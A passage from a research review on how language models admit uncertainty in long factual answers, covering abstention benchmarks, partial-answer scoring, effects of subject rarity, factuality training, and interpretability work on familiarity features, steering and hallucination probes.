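The model could also give a vaguer answer, such as "in the 1840s". Goren and colleagues developed a method that does this after the model has written its text. The model splits the text into claims and gives each a confidence score. For each doubtful claim, it writes increasingly general versions, and the method keeps the most specific one whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. If none qualifies, the method deletes the claim.

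Across five models and two sets of long factual texts, Goren and colleagues found that this balanced errors and retained information better than deleting doubtful claims. In the best case, it improved a combined measure of the two by 35.6%. As with CURE, though, the reader does not learn that the model has dropped a detail.

### One verdict for a whole question

Benchmarks that give each reply a single verdict cannot show whether a model answered the part it could and abstained on the rest. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Models should abstain when, for example, nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false assumption, or necessary information is missing. Each question has one label for whether the model should abstain, and a language model judges, yes or no, whether each reply does. The judge agreed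 with human labels 88% of the time.

The main measure is recall, the share of questions needing abstention on which the model abstained. Recall hardly changed between versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Two models fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 24% lower than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often included doubt that the final answer left out. Letting one of them reason at greater length generally made its answers more accurate but did not improve abstention, and made it worse on some questions. A prompt describing when to abstain helped. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results may not hold for current ones.

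Because the benchmark counts partial answers as abstention, a model could go from admitting one gap to refusing everything without any change in its recall. It would also get the same "no" for abstention whether it invented the botanist's birth year or left it out. Kirichenko and colleagues check accuracy only in replies that don't abstain, so their accuracy measure would not reflect the loss of the correct birthplace and teacher either.

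Neither of the benchmark's labels fits a request that the model can answer only in part. If the request is labeled "should abstain", the model gets full credit for refusing even the parts it knows, and if it is labeled "should not abstain", admitting what it doesn't know counts as excessive caution.

*RefusalBench* (2025) has a similar limitation, although it records why a model refused. Its judge classes a reply as either an attempt to answer or a refusal with a code, such as one for missing information. The judge is instructed to look for these codes even when other text accompanies them. A reply that answered two parts and gave a code for the third could therefore count as a refusal of the whole question.

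### A pilot that scores each part

In a small study, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (November 2026) gave each model a short reference text and a three-part question instead of having it answer from memory. The text covered only some parts of the question, and Mohammadi scored each part separately.

Mohammadi wrote five scenarios on UK immigration, international education and software tools. In one, a user asks whether they must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the payment covers family members. Each scenario came with six versions of the reference text:

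- the first part only
- the second part only
- the third part only
- the first and second parts
- the first and third parts, leaving a gap in the middle
- all three parts

The 30 cases contain 50 parts that the text covers and 40 that it does not. The incomplete texts were meant to lead models to a wrong inference. In the healthcare scenario, the version with a gap in the middle says that people pay the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what they get for it. A model might easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

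A language model judged every part of each reply. It marked a covered part as correctly answered, correctly answered with an unsupported claim added, or needlessly unanswered. It marked an uncovered part as correctly withheld or as containing an unsupported claim. The sixth verdict was a refusal on safety or policy grounds. Skipping an uncovered part without comment counted as correctly withholding it, so the botanist reply that silently leaves a gap would get the same mark as the one that admits it. An added claim counted as an error even if it was true, and so did a claim that followed "I don't know".

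Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and Llama 3.1 8B under two prompts. One prompt supplied only the text, and the other added a sentence telling the model to answer only from the text and to say when the text didn't cover a part. Mohammadi sampled each model five times per case under each prompt, which gave 150 replies and 450 parts per model for each prompt. Haiku 4.5 was also the main judge, and Mohammadi later repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

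| | Haiku 4.5, no instruction | Haiku 4.5, instructed | Llama, no instruction | Llama, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| Covered parts needlessly withheld | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| All parts handled correctly | 54% | 99% | 44% | 87% |
| Added claims, Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 56% | 17% | 41% | 19% |

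Without the extra sentence, both models filled most gaps from their own knowledge. Adding it nearly stopped this, though Llama then also withheld some answers that the text supported. Mohammadi concludes that the main remaining failure is adding an unsupported claim to a correct answer. Usually the model's claim was firmer than the text. For example, a text stating that most programmes require a score of 6.5 became "the score needed is 6.5", and one stating that many job sites prohibit bots became a flat "no".

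The evidence for that conclusion depends on the judge. With Haiku 4.5 judging, the instructed Llama added claims to about 20 covered parts, needlessly withheld about 17 and filled about 12 gaps, so added claims were the most common error by only a small margin. With Sonnet 5.5 judging, Llama added claims to about 47 parts and filled about 18 gaps, while the instructed Haiku added claims to about 42 and filled about four.

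Added claims are also hard for people to identify. Mohammadi compared his own labels with the judge's on samples of 30 parts, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Before he introduced the verdict for added claims, they agreed on 28 parts. Afterwards they agreed on 18, and five of the 12 disagreements were his own mistakes. With clearer rules and new replies, he agreed with Haiku 4.5 on 20 parts and with Sonnet 5.5 on 22. The comparison between Haiku 4.5 and Llama also depended on the judge. Without the instruction, Haiku 4.5 handled more parts correctly than Llama by 10 percentage points when it judged its own replies, but there was no clear difference when Sonnet 5.5 was the judge.

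Mohammadi also tried RAGAS, a tool that measures what share of a reply's statements the supplied text supports. None of the 20 replies he tested got a perfect score, including five he considered free of unsupported claims. This is partly because RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. *FActScore*'s annotators treated a similar admission as an error.

The pilot is small. One person wrote the cases and the rules and labelled the samples, and both judges come from the same model family. The pilot also bears only indirectly on memory. A model with a reference text can check whether the text mentions the birth year, but it has no comparable record of the facts it learned in training. In the *UNCLE* tests, a prompt also told untrained models to express uncertainty, yet they rarely did so in long answers. Different models and questions may explain some of that contrast.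 Still, the pilot suggests that small models can already answer two parts and withhold the third. In a biography, it is probably harder for them to identify which facts are missing.

### Partial recall from memory

SLAQ's five-part questions measure partial recall, but the scoring gives models no credit for admitting what they don't know. A newer test, *ElephantBench*, covers a narrower kind of incomplete knowledge. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. The models had to answer without documents or search.

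The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave all the accounts on 52.4% of the questions, only some of them on 45.3%, and none or a wrong one on 2.4%. Larger models failed completely less often, but many of the answers they gained were partial. Between the smallest and largest versions of Qwen3.5, complete failures fell from 81.4% to 8.5%, while partial answers rose from 17.0% to 59.2%. As models learn more, more of their answers may be correct but incomplete, so a simple choice between answering and abstaining may suit fewer questions.

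Not all of these partial answers are faults. Pan and colleagues required independent support for every account, but they acknowledge that a source may still be wrong, so a model might sensibly leave out a mistaken date. The scoring also treats "I don't know" as a failure, just like an invented date, and a reply that gives one date and mentions that sources disagree scores the same as one that gives the date without qualification. The test therefore measures how often models leave something out, but not whether they recognise the omission.

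### Naming what is missing

A reply that admits a gap has to identify what is missing. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a model to do this when it refuses. One of their examples asks for the value of x² + y but never defines y, so a useful refusal would point out that y is undefined. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 4,600 worked examples and then trained it with GRPO on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions.

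On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. On an answerable question, it earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 1 for saying "I don't know". It earns a further point for replying in the required format. The table shows results on about 2,900 test questions.

| Model | Answerable: right | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with the right explanation |
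|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Full training without the reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Training without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The trained model explained what was missing more often than DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, which did so on 46.5% of the unanswerable questions. But the reward for explanations accounted for only about five points of the gain. The worked examples mattered more, since a version trained without them refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions but explained only 8.5% correctly. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with five examples in its prompt reached 60.1% without further training.

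Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, because accuracy was higher than before training. But the last row of the table suggests that including unanswerable questions in the training data made this gain smaller. When the unanswerable questions were left out, the model almost never refused answerable questions, and its accuracy on them was about 10 points higher.

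This kind of training has limited relevance to the botanist's biography. A question about her birth year has an answer, so the reward would treat it as answerable. "I don't know" would then lose a point while a wrong year would lose nothing, so a model that recognised the question as answerable would do best to guess, however unsure it was. The reward teaches the model to recognise unanswerable questions, but not gaps in its own knowledge. It also requires the model to refuse the whole question before giving the explanation, so on the three-part request the model could not earn it by giving the place and teacher and admitting that it doesn't know the year.

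## Rare and well-known subjects

A model's training text mentions an obscure botanist far less often than it mentions Charles Darwin, so the model is likely to know less about her. A model that admitted doubt in the right places would therefore hedge, omit or decline more often when writing about her. Researchers have repeatedly found that models make more errors about rare subjects. It is less clear whether models also express more doubt about them, partly because some scores fall both when a model makes more errors and when it declines more often.

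### Measuring rarity

The ideal measure would be how often each fact appears in the training text. Few researchers have access to that text, so they use substitutes, each with its own faults.

| Substitute | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Views of the subject's Wikipedia page | Reflects readers' current interest, so an actor in a new series can outrank a well-documented medieval king |
| Mentions of the subject in Wikipedia | Software that links names to people can miss some mentions |
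| Number of properties in a database such as Wikidata | A star can have many catalogue entries although hardly anyone writes about it |
| Perplexity of the name | Depends on how predictable the name is, so an obscure John Baker looks common |
| Matches in a large text collection | Counts everyone who shares the name, and the model may have learned from other text |

In *FActScore*, Min and colleagues measured how well known a person was by the larger of two figures, page views and mentions in Wikipedia, because either one alone could understate it. They sorted people by this figure into five bands, from under 100 to 100,000 or more.

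A language model gives each fragment of a name a probability, and the name's perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A name of two fragments with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 has a perplexity of 100. Measuring rarity this way requires no database, so it also works for subjects without a Wikipedia page.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, counted each term's exact matches in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion word fragments. They called a term common if it appeared at least 500 times and rare if it appeared at most 15 times. One of the models they tested, OLMo-7B, was trained on Dolma, so for that model the count is close to the ideal measure of how often the term appeared in its training data.

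All of these substitutes describe the subject, not the fact. Millions of texts mention Einstein, but few of them name his landlords.

### More errors about rare people

In Min and colleagues' 2023 human evaluation, the share of claims in ChatGPT's biographies that were supported by Wikipedia fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the rarest. For PerplexityAI, which searches the web, the share fell by about half. Some of this decline could come from short Wikipedia articles that leave out true facts. If one in ten of the unsupported claims were true, as in Min and colleagues' web check, ChatGPT's 16% would rise to about 24%, still far below 80%.

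These figures cover only the biographies that ChatGPT wrote. In some of them, more than four in five claims lacked support, so ChatGPT often failed to decline when it should have. Min and colleagues give only an overall refusal rate, so their results don't show whether ChatGPT declined more often for rarer people.

Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact without web access, but that such tests tend to use topics that are well documented online. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) similarly warns that tests built around well-known facts may hide how severe the errors are on rare ones.

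### Comparing models that decline different subjects

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, tested 15 models on 7,919 people, places, products and other subjects that users had mentioned to chatbots. About half had no Wikipedia page. The researchers asked the models for a paragraph on each subject and checked every claim against web pages they had collected beforehand. They measured rarity by the perplexity of the subject's name under Llama-3-8B.

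Models without web search did clearly worse on rarer subjects, while the scores of those with search fell less. But this comparison used a strict score, which gives a reply 1 if every claim is supported and 0 if any claim is wrong or the model declines. The score would therefore fall even if a model became more cautious exactly where it should. Scores fell most for Mixtral-8x22B, which declined about 5% of all subjects, and Claude 3 Opus, which declined about 16%. Refusals may explain more of the fall for Claude than for Mixtral, but the strict score doesn't distinguish refusals from errors.

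The ordinary score leaves out refusals, so it can instead favor models that decline many requests. Claude 3 Haiku answered the fewest requests and came first on this score. The researchers therefore also compared the five best models only on subjects that none of them had declined.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects answered | 72.6% | 95.5% |
| Claims supported, all subjects the model answered | 93.4% | 92.3% |
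| Claims supported, matched subjects | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| Replies with every claim supported, matched subjects | 33.2% | 39.7% |

GPT-4o scores higher than Haiku on matched subjects. Zhao, Goyal and colleagues conclude that Haiku had led before matching because it declined the harder subjects. The figures imply that about 83% of GPT-4o's claims were correct on the harder subjects it answered outside the matched set. Haiku may still have been right to decline these subjects if it knew less about them. The paper gives the size of the matched set as 5,891 subjects, but Haiku's response rate implies that it answered only about 5,750.

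The response rates are a limited measure of doubt because the researchers' program counted some replies that admitted a single gap as full refusals. It searched for stock phrases, and some of these, such as "is not mentioned", counted wherever they appeared in the reply. If a model wrote a sound paragraph about the botanist and added that her birth year "is not mentioned" in the sources it knew, the program would record a refusal of the whole request.

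### What models do when they run out of facts

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) studied what models write when they lack the facts a prompt asks for. It distinguished three "fallback behaviours": repeating earlier text word for word, rephrasing it, and inventing new facts. The study mainly used the Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data.

Larger models repeated themselves less and invented more. The researchers asked for lists of facts about made-up people, such as the works of a nonexistent manga artist. Models with under a billion parameters invented about 15% of their answers, while larger models invented over 30%. Most of the other answers were repetitions. The Pythia models never abstained. The prompt asked for 25 items, which encourages invention, but the pattern remained when the researchers asked real questions without giving a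 number. The larger Pythia models then averaged 6.2 invented answers per list, compared with 2.9 for the smaller ones.

Biographies showed the same trend. The researchers took 25 people from each of *FActScore*'s five popularity bands, and for the rarest people, larger Pythia models made more claims and more false ones. In this experiment, rarity predicted errors but didn't lead the models to admit doubt. The errors also became harder to notice as model size increased, shifting from repeated sentences to invented careers.

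Asking models to be cautious did not reliably help. When the researchers told instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of and then stop, nearly all of them invented more than they had without the instruction. Llama 3 70B was more restrained in the main experiment, often ending its lists early or changing the subject, but about the same share of the facts it gave were false.

Pythia's base models had no training in declining requests, so the experiment shows what abstention training has to change, not what it achieves.

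### Shorter biographies after factuality training

In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give the clearest evidence that training can make a model more cautious about rarer subjects in long text. They trained a model called FenCE to check each claim against documents and explain its verdict, and used it to train Llama-3-8B.

For each prompt, Llama wrote several replies and FenCE checked the claims. When FenCE rejected a claim, the researchers asked Llama, without showing it any documents, whether the claim was factual. If Llama answered "unknown", it deleted the claim, which avoids training it to state facts it barely knows. Otherwise, it corrected the claim using FenCE's explanation. Supervised fine-tuning and then DPO taught Llama to prefer the replies with the highest share of factual claims.

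On 100 biographies, the trained model averaged 20.4 true claims, up from 17.8 before training, and 10.8 false ones, down from 17.2. It wrote less than before about unfamiliar people and more about popular ones. It declined more often for little-known people, for example by apologising that it was not familiar with them, and almost never for well-known ones. This fits Kang and colleagues' explanation that models respond to unfamiliar questions with the answers they learned to give to such questions.

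The result is encouraging because the caution appeared on the subjects the model knew least about. But that caution took the form of refusals and shorter text, and Xie and colleagues did not count hedges. The training also did not encourage Llama to hedge, because it deleted doubtful claims without replacing them with admissions of doubt.

The shorter text also doesn't show that the model identified its doubtful claims. Suppose a model makes 30 claims about Darwin, 80% of them true, and 30 about the botanist, 30% of them true. Together, 55% of its claims are true. If it now drops 20 of the claims about the botanist at random, the combined share rises to 67.5%, although the model has only learned to write less about her. Xie and colleagues calculate accuracy from combined totals like these. They also found gains within every popularity band, so changes in length between bands cannot explain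 all of the improvement. But the model's accuracy still varies between people in the same band, so the same effect could occur there.

Another comparison suggests that deleting unknown claims did little to improve accuracy. When the researchers had Llama correct every false claim, whether or not it had answered "unknown", 64.4% of the trained model's claims were factual, compared with 65.4% for the full method. To test whether the model had learned the claim rule, they would have needed to compare the claims it dropped with those it kept about the same person.

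### Unfamiliar names and newer models

Recent studies of unfamiliar subjects mostly use short questions or ask models to judge text. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names and terms to make more than 60,000 fake ones, such as a conference called *Methods in Intelligent Human*. Any information a model gives about them is invented, so the researchers only had to check whether each of the 21 models they tested abstained.

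Six widely used open models wrongly accepted a made-up subject 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% when asked what it meant. For made-up terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger difference, at 2.8% and 35.0%. Asking what a subject means implies that it exists, and so does requesting a biography. A model might therefore recognise that it doesn't know a name when a user asks directly, but invent a life story when a user requests one. The researchers left people out of the benchmark, so the experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

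Jung and Gonen then compared made-up subjects with real ones by calculating abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of subject. The rates for made-up subjects correlated strongly with those for rare subjects (0.755) and weakly with those for common ones (0.322). They conclude that invented names can stand in for rare ones in tests. The correlation shows that models that often decline questions about made-up subjects also tend to decline questions about rare ones, but the two rates could still differ. The models that abstained most on made-up subjects also tended to decline more questions about common ones, so some of their caution was indiscriminate.

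A refusal can still contain invented facts. Of 64 abstaining replies that the researchers read closely, 23 made specific claims about related subjects, and 11 of those 23 contained false information.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They showed each model encyclopedia-style descriptions of made-up subjects and asked whether the text contained invented content, allowing "uncertain" as an answer. The stronger models generally chose "uncertain" more often, while some smaller ones gave firm verdicts. This suggests that the stronger models are better at noticing unfamiliar names. But models can express doubt more easily when judging a text than when writing one, because the judging task offers "uncertain" as an answer.

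### Obscure facts about famous people

A model can be cautious about rare subjects by reacting to the name alone, writing freely if the name is familiar and otherwise declining or writing little. Models have internal signals of whether they recognise a name, so this rule would be easy to learn. The rule fails when the model lacks a particular fact about a famous person.

A hypothetical test shows how well the rule can hide this failure. It covers 50 famous and 50 obscure people, with ten facts about each. The model knows 80% of the facts about the famous people and 20% of those about the obscure ones. It gives an answer for every fact about the famous people and declines every request about the obscure ones.

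| | Famous people | Obscure people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts stated | 400 of 400 | 0 of 100 | 400 of 500 |
| Unknown facts withheld | 0 of 100 | 400 of 400 | 400 of 500 |

The model scores 80% on both measures, far better than any model in *UNCLE* did on long answers. Yet it never distinguishes between facts about the same person. One in five of its statements about famous people is false, and it flags none of them as uncertain. A test that includes people of all levels of fame and reports only totals would make this look like excellent caution. Scoring facts about the same person against each other would reveal the problem, as comparing units within one reply did in SALT.

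Training on whole replies doesn't correct the rule either. If the break-even confidence is 50%, a model that judges a biography by its average confidence should write about the famous person, where that average is 80%, and decline to write about the obscure one, where it is 20%. It would make the same choices by looking only at the name.

Two studies suggest that a subject's fame is a poor predictor of whether a model knows a particular fact about it. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined how models assign standard codes to medical terms in clinical text. It found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a medical concept was and whether models invented a code for it. This may be because doctors' notes and articles often mention common diseases but seldom include their codes, so models rarely see the codes even for familiar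 diseases.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested short questions about scientists in which one detail rules out a tempting wrong candidate. The researchers scored fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. Models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one setting, a GPT model's error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the errors to learned associations between people and particular awards, institutions or fields, which can override the deciding detail, rather than to fame. If the same happens in a biography, a model that doesn't know where a well-known physicist studied could name a university that physicists often attend, and the physicist's familiar name would not prompt it to hold back.

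Jung and Gonen found some sign that models can separate a subject from its attributes. When models abstained, they were more likely to accept that the subject was real and decline only the attribute in question when the subject was common than when it was rare or made up. A model writing a biography needs to be able to do this. However, many of these replies may have been correct answers, such as that a concept has no date or place of origin, rather than signs that the model recognised a gap in what it had learned.

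Researchers could train on both known and unknown facts about the same people, so that a model can't use the name alone to decide whether to admit doubt. If the correct reply is "I don't know" for Einstein's landlord and "Ulm" for his birthplace, the model has to judge each fact separately. A dataset of short questions can include such pairs, but in long text the model would still have to make that judgement partway through a paragraph, just after writing correct sentences about Einstein.

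## What model internals show

A model needs an internal signal of whether it knows a fact to express doubt about the right sentences in a biography. Training on short questions could teach a model to act on this signal in long answers too, if both kinds of answer use it. The training may do little for long answers if they use a different signal, or if the signal only marks names as familiar. Researchers look for such signals in a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer for every piece of text.

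### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction, called a feature, is active on only a small share of text, so researchers can often tell what it represents by reading the passages that activate it.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this tool to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They had the base model, the version before chat training, complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then looked for features that were active much more often on one group than the other.

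The features that best distinguished known from unknown names were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, features for unknown names were active more often and features for known names less often.

The researchers then steered the chat version of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations. Adding the unknown-name direction made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise declined to describe, but lowered its overall refusal rate only slightly. Refusals dropped sharply when the researchers altered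 the model's weights so that no component could add to its activations in the unknown-name direction. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoder had learned these features from the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that chat training attached refusal to an existing recognition mechanism. This is encouraging for transfer to long text, because a signal that models learn from ordinary text should be available in formats other than trivia questions.

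The features also affect how the model recalls facts. Certain parts of the model, called attention heads, copy facts from the position of a name to the position where the model will write the answer. These heads attend less to unknown names, and steering with the unknown-name feature made them attend less to known names too.

But a feature that marks names cannot identify which fact a model is missing. A name counted as "known" if the model got two answers right, even if it lacked other facts. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, that relates to the whole question. It is active on text such as news reports that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. Its level just before a reply begins separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In a biography, that point comes before the first claim, so the measurement gives a single value for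 the whole text.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related pathway in the company's model Claude that leads to "I don't know". It is active by default, but features for known names suppress it. The researchers suggest that hallucinations often occur when these features suppress the pathway by mistake. If so, the pathway could be one mechanism behind caution that depends only on the name. Transfer to long text depends on whether the pathway becomes active again mid-paragraph, when the model reaches a date it doesn't know. No published test seems to have followed these features while a model writes a paragraph.

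### Steering versus normal use

Steering can work even if the model doesn't normally use the feature, because the push may be far larger than anything that occurs naturally. Ferrando and colleagues used pushes about twice the size of the activations they added them to. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the same two features in Gemma 2 2B at the values they naturally take.

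The researchers first reproduced the steering effect, which raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown names. They then set the unknown-name feature to a value near the top of its natural range, only at the position of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. When they raised the feature at that position to the level steering reaches, abstention rose by 12 points.

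A stricter test paired questions of the same type about a known and an unknown name and swapped the feature's values between them. Copying the value from the unknown name to the known one tests whether the feature is enough to cause abstention, and copying it the other way tests whether abstention depends on the feature. The table gives the share of the natural difference in abstention that each swap reproduced or removed.

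| What Che and Li swapped | Model | Unknown to known: difference reproduced | Known to unknown: difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Average difference between known and unknown names | Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Average difference between known and unknown names | Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on unknown names than on known ones, and the unknown-name feature accounted for only three or four points of that gap. Neither published feature had any effect distinguishable from zero. The test can detect effects at natural values, because a direction for refusing instructions raised refusals by 29 points in a similar check.

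The average difference in the last two rows is a direction that Che and Li computed directly from the activations, without an autoencoder. In Llama, this direction was nearly enough to cause abstention, but removing it changed little, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information. The models seem to have a signal of familiarity, but it is probably spread over many features and positions, and researchers cannot identify it with one feature.

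Other studies disagree about how closely recognition and refusal are connected. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) steered a model along a familiarity direction using Polish prompts. Steering away from "familiar" raised refusals from 23.8% to 100%, and steering towards it on unknown and invented names cut refusals from 72.6% to zero. Random directions of the same size only garbled the output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated invented names, such as the country Norlandia, from real ones. But this direction made refusal words less likely, and removing it left the model's next word almost unchanged. A model can therefore clearly separate invented names from real ones internally without this leading it to decline.

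Part of the signal may not concern knowledge. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares three reasons for declining to answer: the question is ambiguous, it lies beyond the model's knowledge, or it asks for something harmful. The researchers built pairs of questions that differ in as little as one phrase, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. For each reason, they averaged the difference in activations at the end of the paired questions to get a direction.

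Adding any of these directions in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Each direction also affected abstention for the other two reasons, so the three share a component. If abstention training mainly strengthens that component, a model would refuse more requests for biographies without getting better at choosing which claims to doubt. Itai and colleagues relied on steering, so their results do not show how much the model uses these directions without it.

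### Probes trained on one format and tested on the other

Researchers can use a probe to look for a signal without assuming that it corresponds to a single feature. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations while a model writes. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, labelled the entities in replies to LongFact prompts as supported or not. The probe reads a late layer and gives each fragment of text a probability of being invented. An entity's score is the highest probability among its fragments.

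The labels are imperfect. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity is computed on the token the model chose, and entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Neither requires training. The probes were trained on a mix of long and short text, and the version with adapters also adds small sets of weights to the model itself.

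| Method | LongFact (long) | Medical prompts (long) | TriviaQA (short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Entropy | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Obeso and colleagues then trained linear probes on only one format and tested them on both. On short questions, probes trained on long text came within 0.05 of those trained on short questions. On long text, probes trained on short questions scored about 0.10 below those trained on long text, however many training examples they had. If the probes trained on long text scored about 0.85, as in the table, those trained on short questions scored about 0.75. That is well above chance, so short questions and long text share some of the signal, but it is no better than perplexity.

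In *UNCLE*, training on paragraphs also carried over to short questions better than the reverse, but the two results may have different causes. The training in *UNCLE* changed what the models wrote. A linear probe is trained only to read a model's activations and doesn't change the model, so it could work perfectly on paragraphs written by a model that never expresses doubt.

The probe result also has a simpler explanation. A long reply contains many labelled names, dates and citations in different positions, while a trivia reply contains one labelled answer. Because long replies are more varied, any classifier is likely to transfer better from long replies to trivia than from trivia to long replies. The probes trained on long replies may also have learned quirks of the labelling process, which would help them on the long test because the same process produced its labels.

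Probes worked nearly as well when a model read another model's text, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of their results on the model's own text. They therefore can't be detecting only whether the model has just retrieved a fact. They may detect that a claim is unfamiliar to the model, or that it is of a kind that is often wrong, such as an exact citation. Either signal would help find errors, but only the first would be much evidence of what the model knows.

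A separate program can use a probe's scores even if the model doesn't. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA by stopping a reply and substituting "I don't know" whenever a fragment's score passed a threshold. Accuracy on the remaining answers rose, but reducing hallucinations substantially meant losing about half of the correct answers.

### Which components each answer uses

ul Islam and colleagues compared the two formats by identifying the parts of a model that each answer depends on. They set the output of one attention head or MLP layer, another type of component, to zero at a time, and measured how far the model's score for the correct fragment of the answer changed:

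importance = (score before − score after) / score before

They then added components in order of importance until the set recovered at least 90% of the original score. They did this for every fragment of the short and the long answer, which gave two groups of component sets to compare. Their measures of similarity included the number of components found in both sets divided by the number found in at least one, and the correlation between the importance rankings of attention heads.

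The comparison covered 240 facts from four Qwen models with roughly one to four billion parameters. The models had gotten half of these facts right in both formats and half right in only one. The average overlap was 0.316 for the first group and 0.272 for the second. A simple classifier using six such measures predicted a fact's group with 78% accuracy according to the abstract, or 76% according to the detailed results, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single measure was the ranking of attention heads, with an AUROC of 0.83.

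These results fit the idea that a model answers correctly in both formats when it recalls the fact in a similar way in each. But the researchers left out facts that a model got wrong in both formats, so every mismatched pair contains a wrong answer and no matched pair does. The classifier may therefore be detecting failed recall rather than a difference between short and long text. The method also requires the correct answer in advance, so it could not be used to warn of a failed recall while a model writes. It tests recall of facts and does not show whether the model registers its own doubt in the same way in both formats.

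### Why word probabilities can miss what a probe finds

Some evidence seems to contradict the idea that long text contains a usable signal. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, had Llama-3-8B answer 200 LongFact prompts, split the replies into claims and checked them with Google. Word probability and entropy did not separate 223 false claims from 223 true ones reliably better than chance. This held whether they used the average over the whole claim, only its least certain fragments or only fragments related to names and other entities.

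Qin and colleagues explain that a claim's probability reflects the model's confidence in a particular wording as well as in the fact. In an invented example, two claims are each ten tokens long and end in a birth year, but the year in the second is wrong.

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the year | 90% | 30% |
| Probability of the other nine fragments | 90% for seven, 30% for two | 90% for all nine |
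| Average (geometric mean) | 72% | 81% |
| Lowest probability in the claim | 30% | 30% |

In the true claim, the two improbable fragments come at points where several phrasings would work equally well. The average probability makes the false claim look more reliable, and the lowest probability doesn't distinguish the two claims. A trivia answer consists almost entirely of the fact, so wording matters less, which may be why entropy did so well on TriviaQA.

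Qin and colleagues restricted their analysis to entities and it did not help, so wording can't be the whole explanation. The model may have made some of the errors with high confidence.

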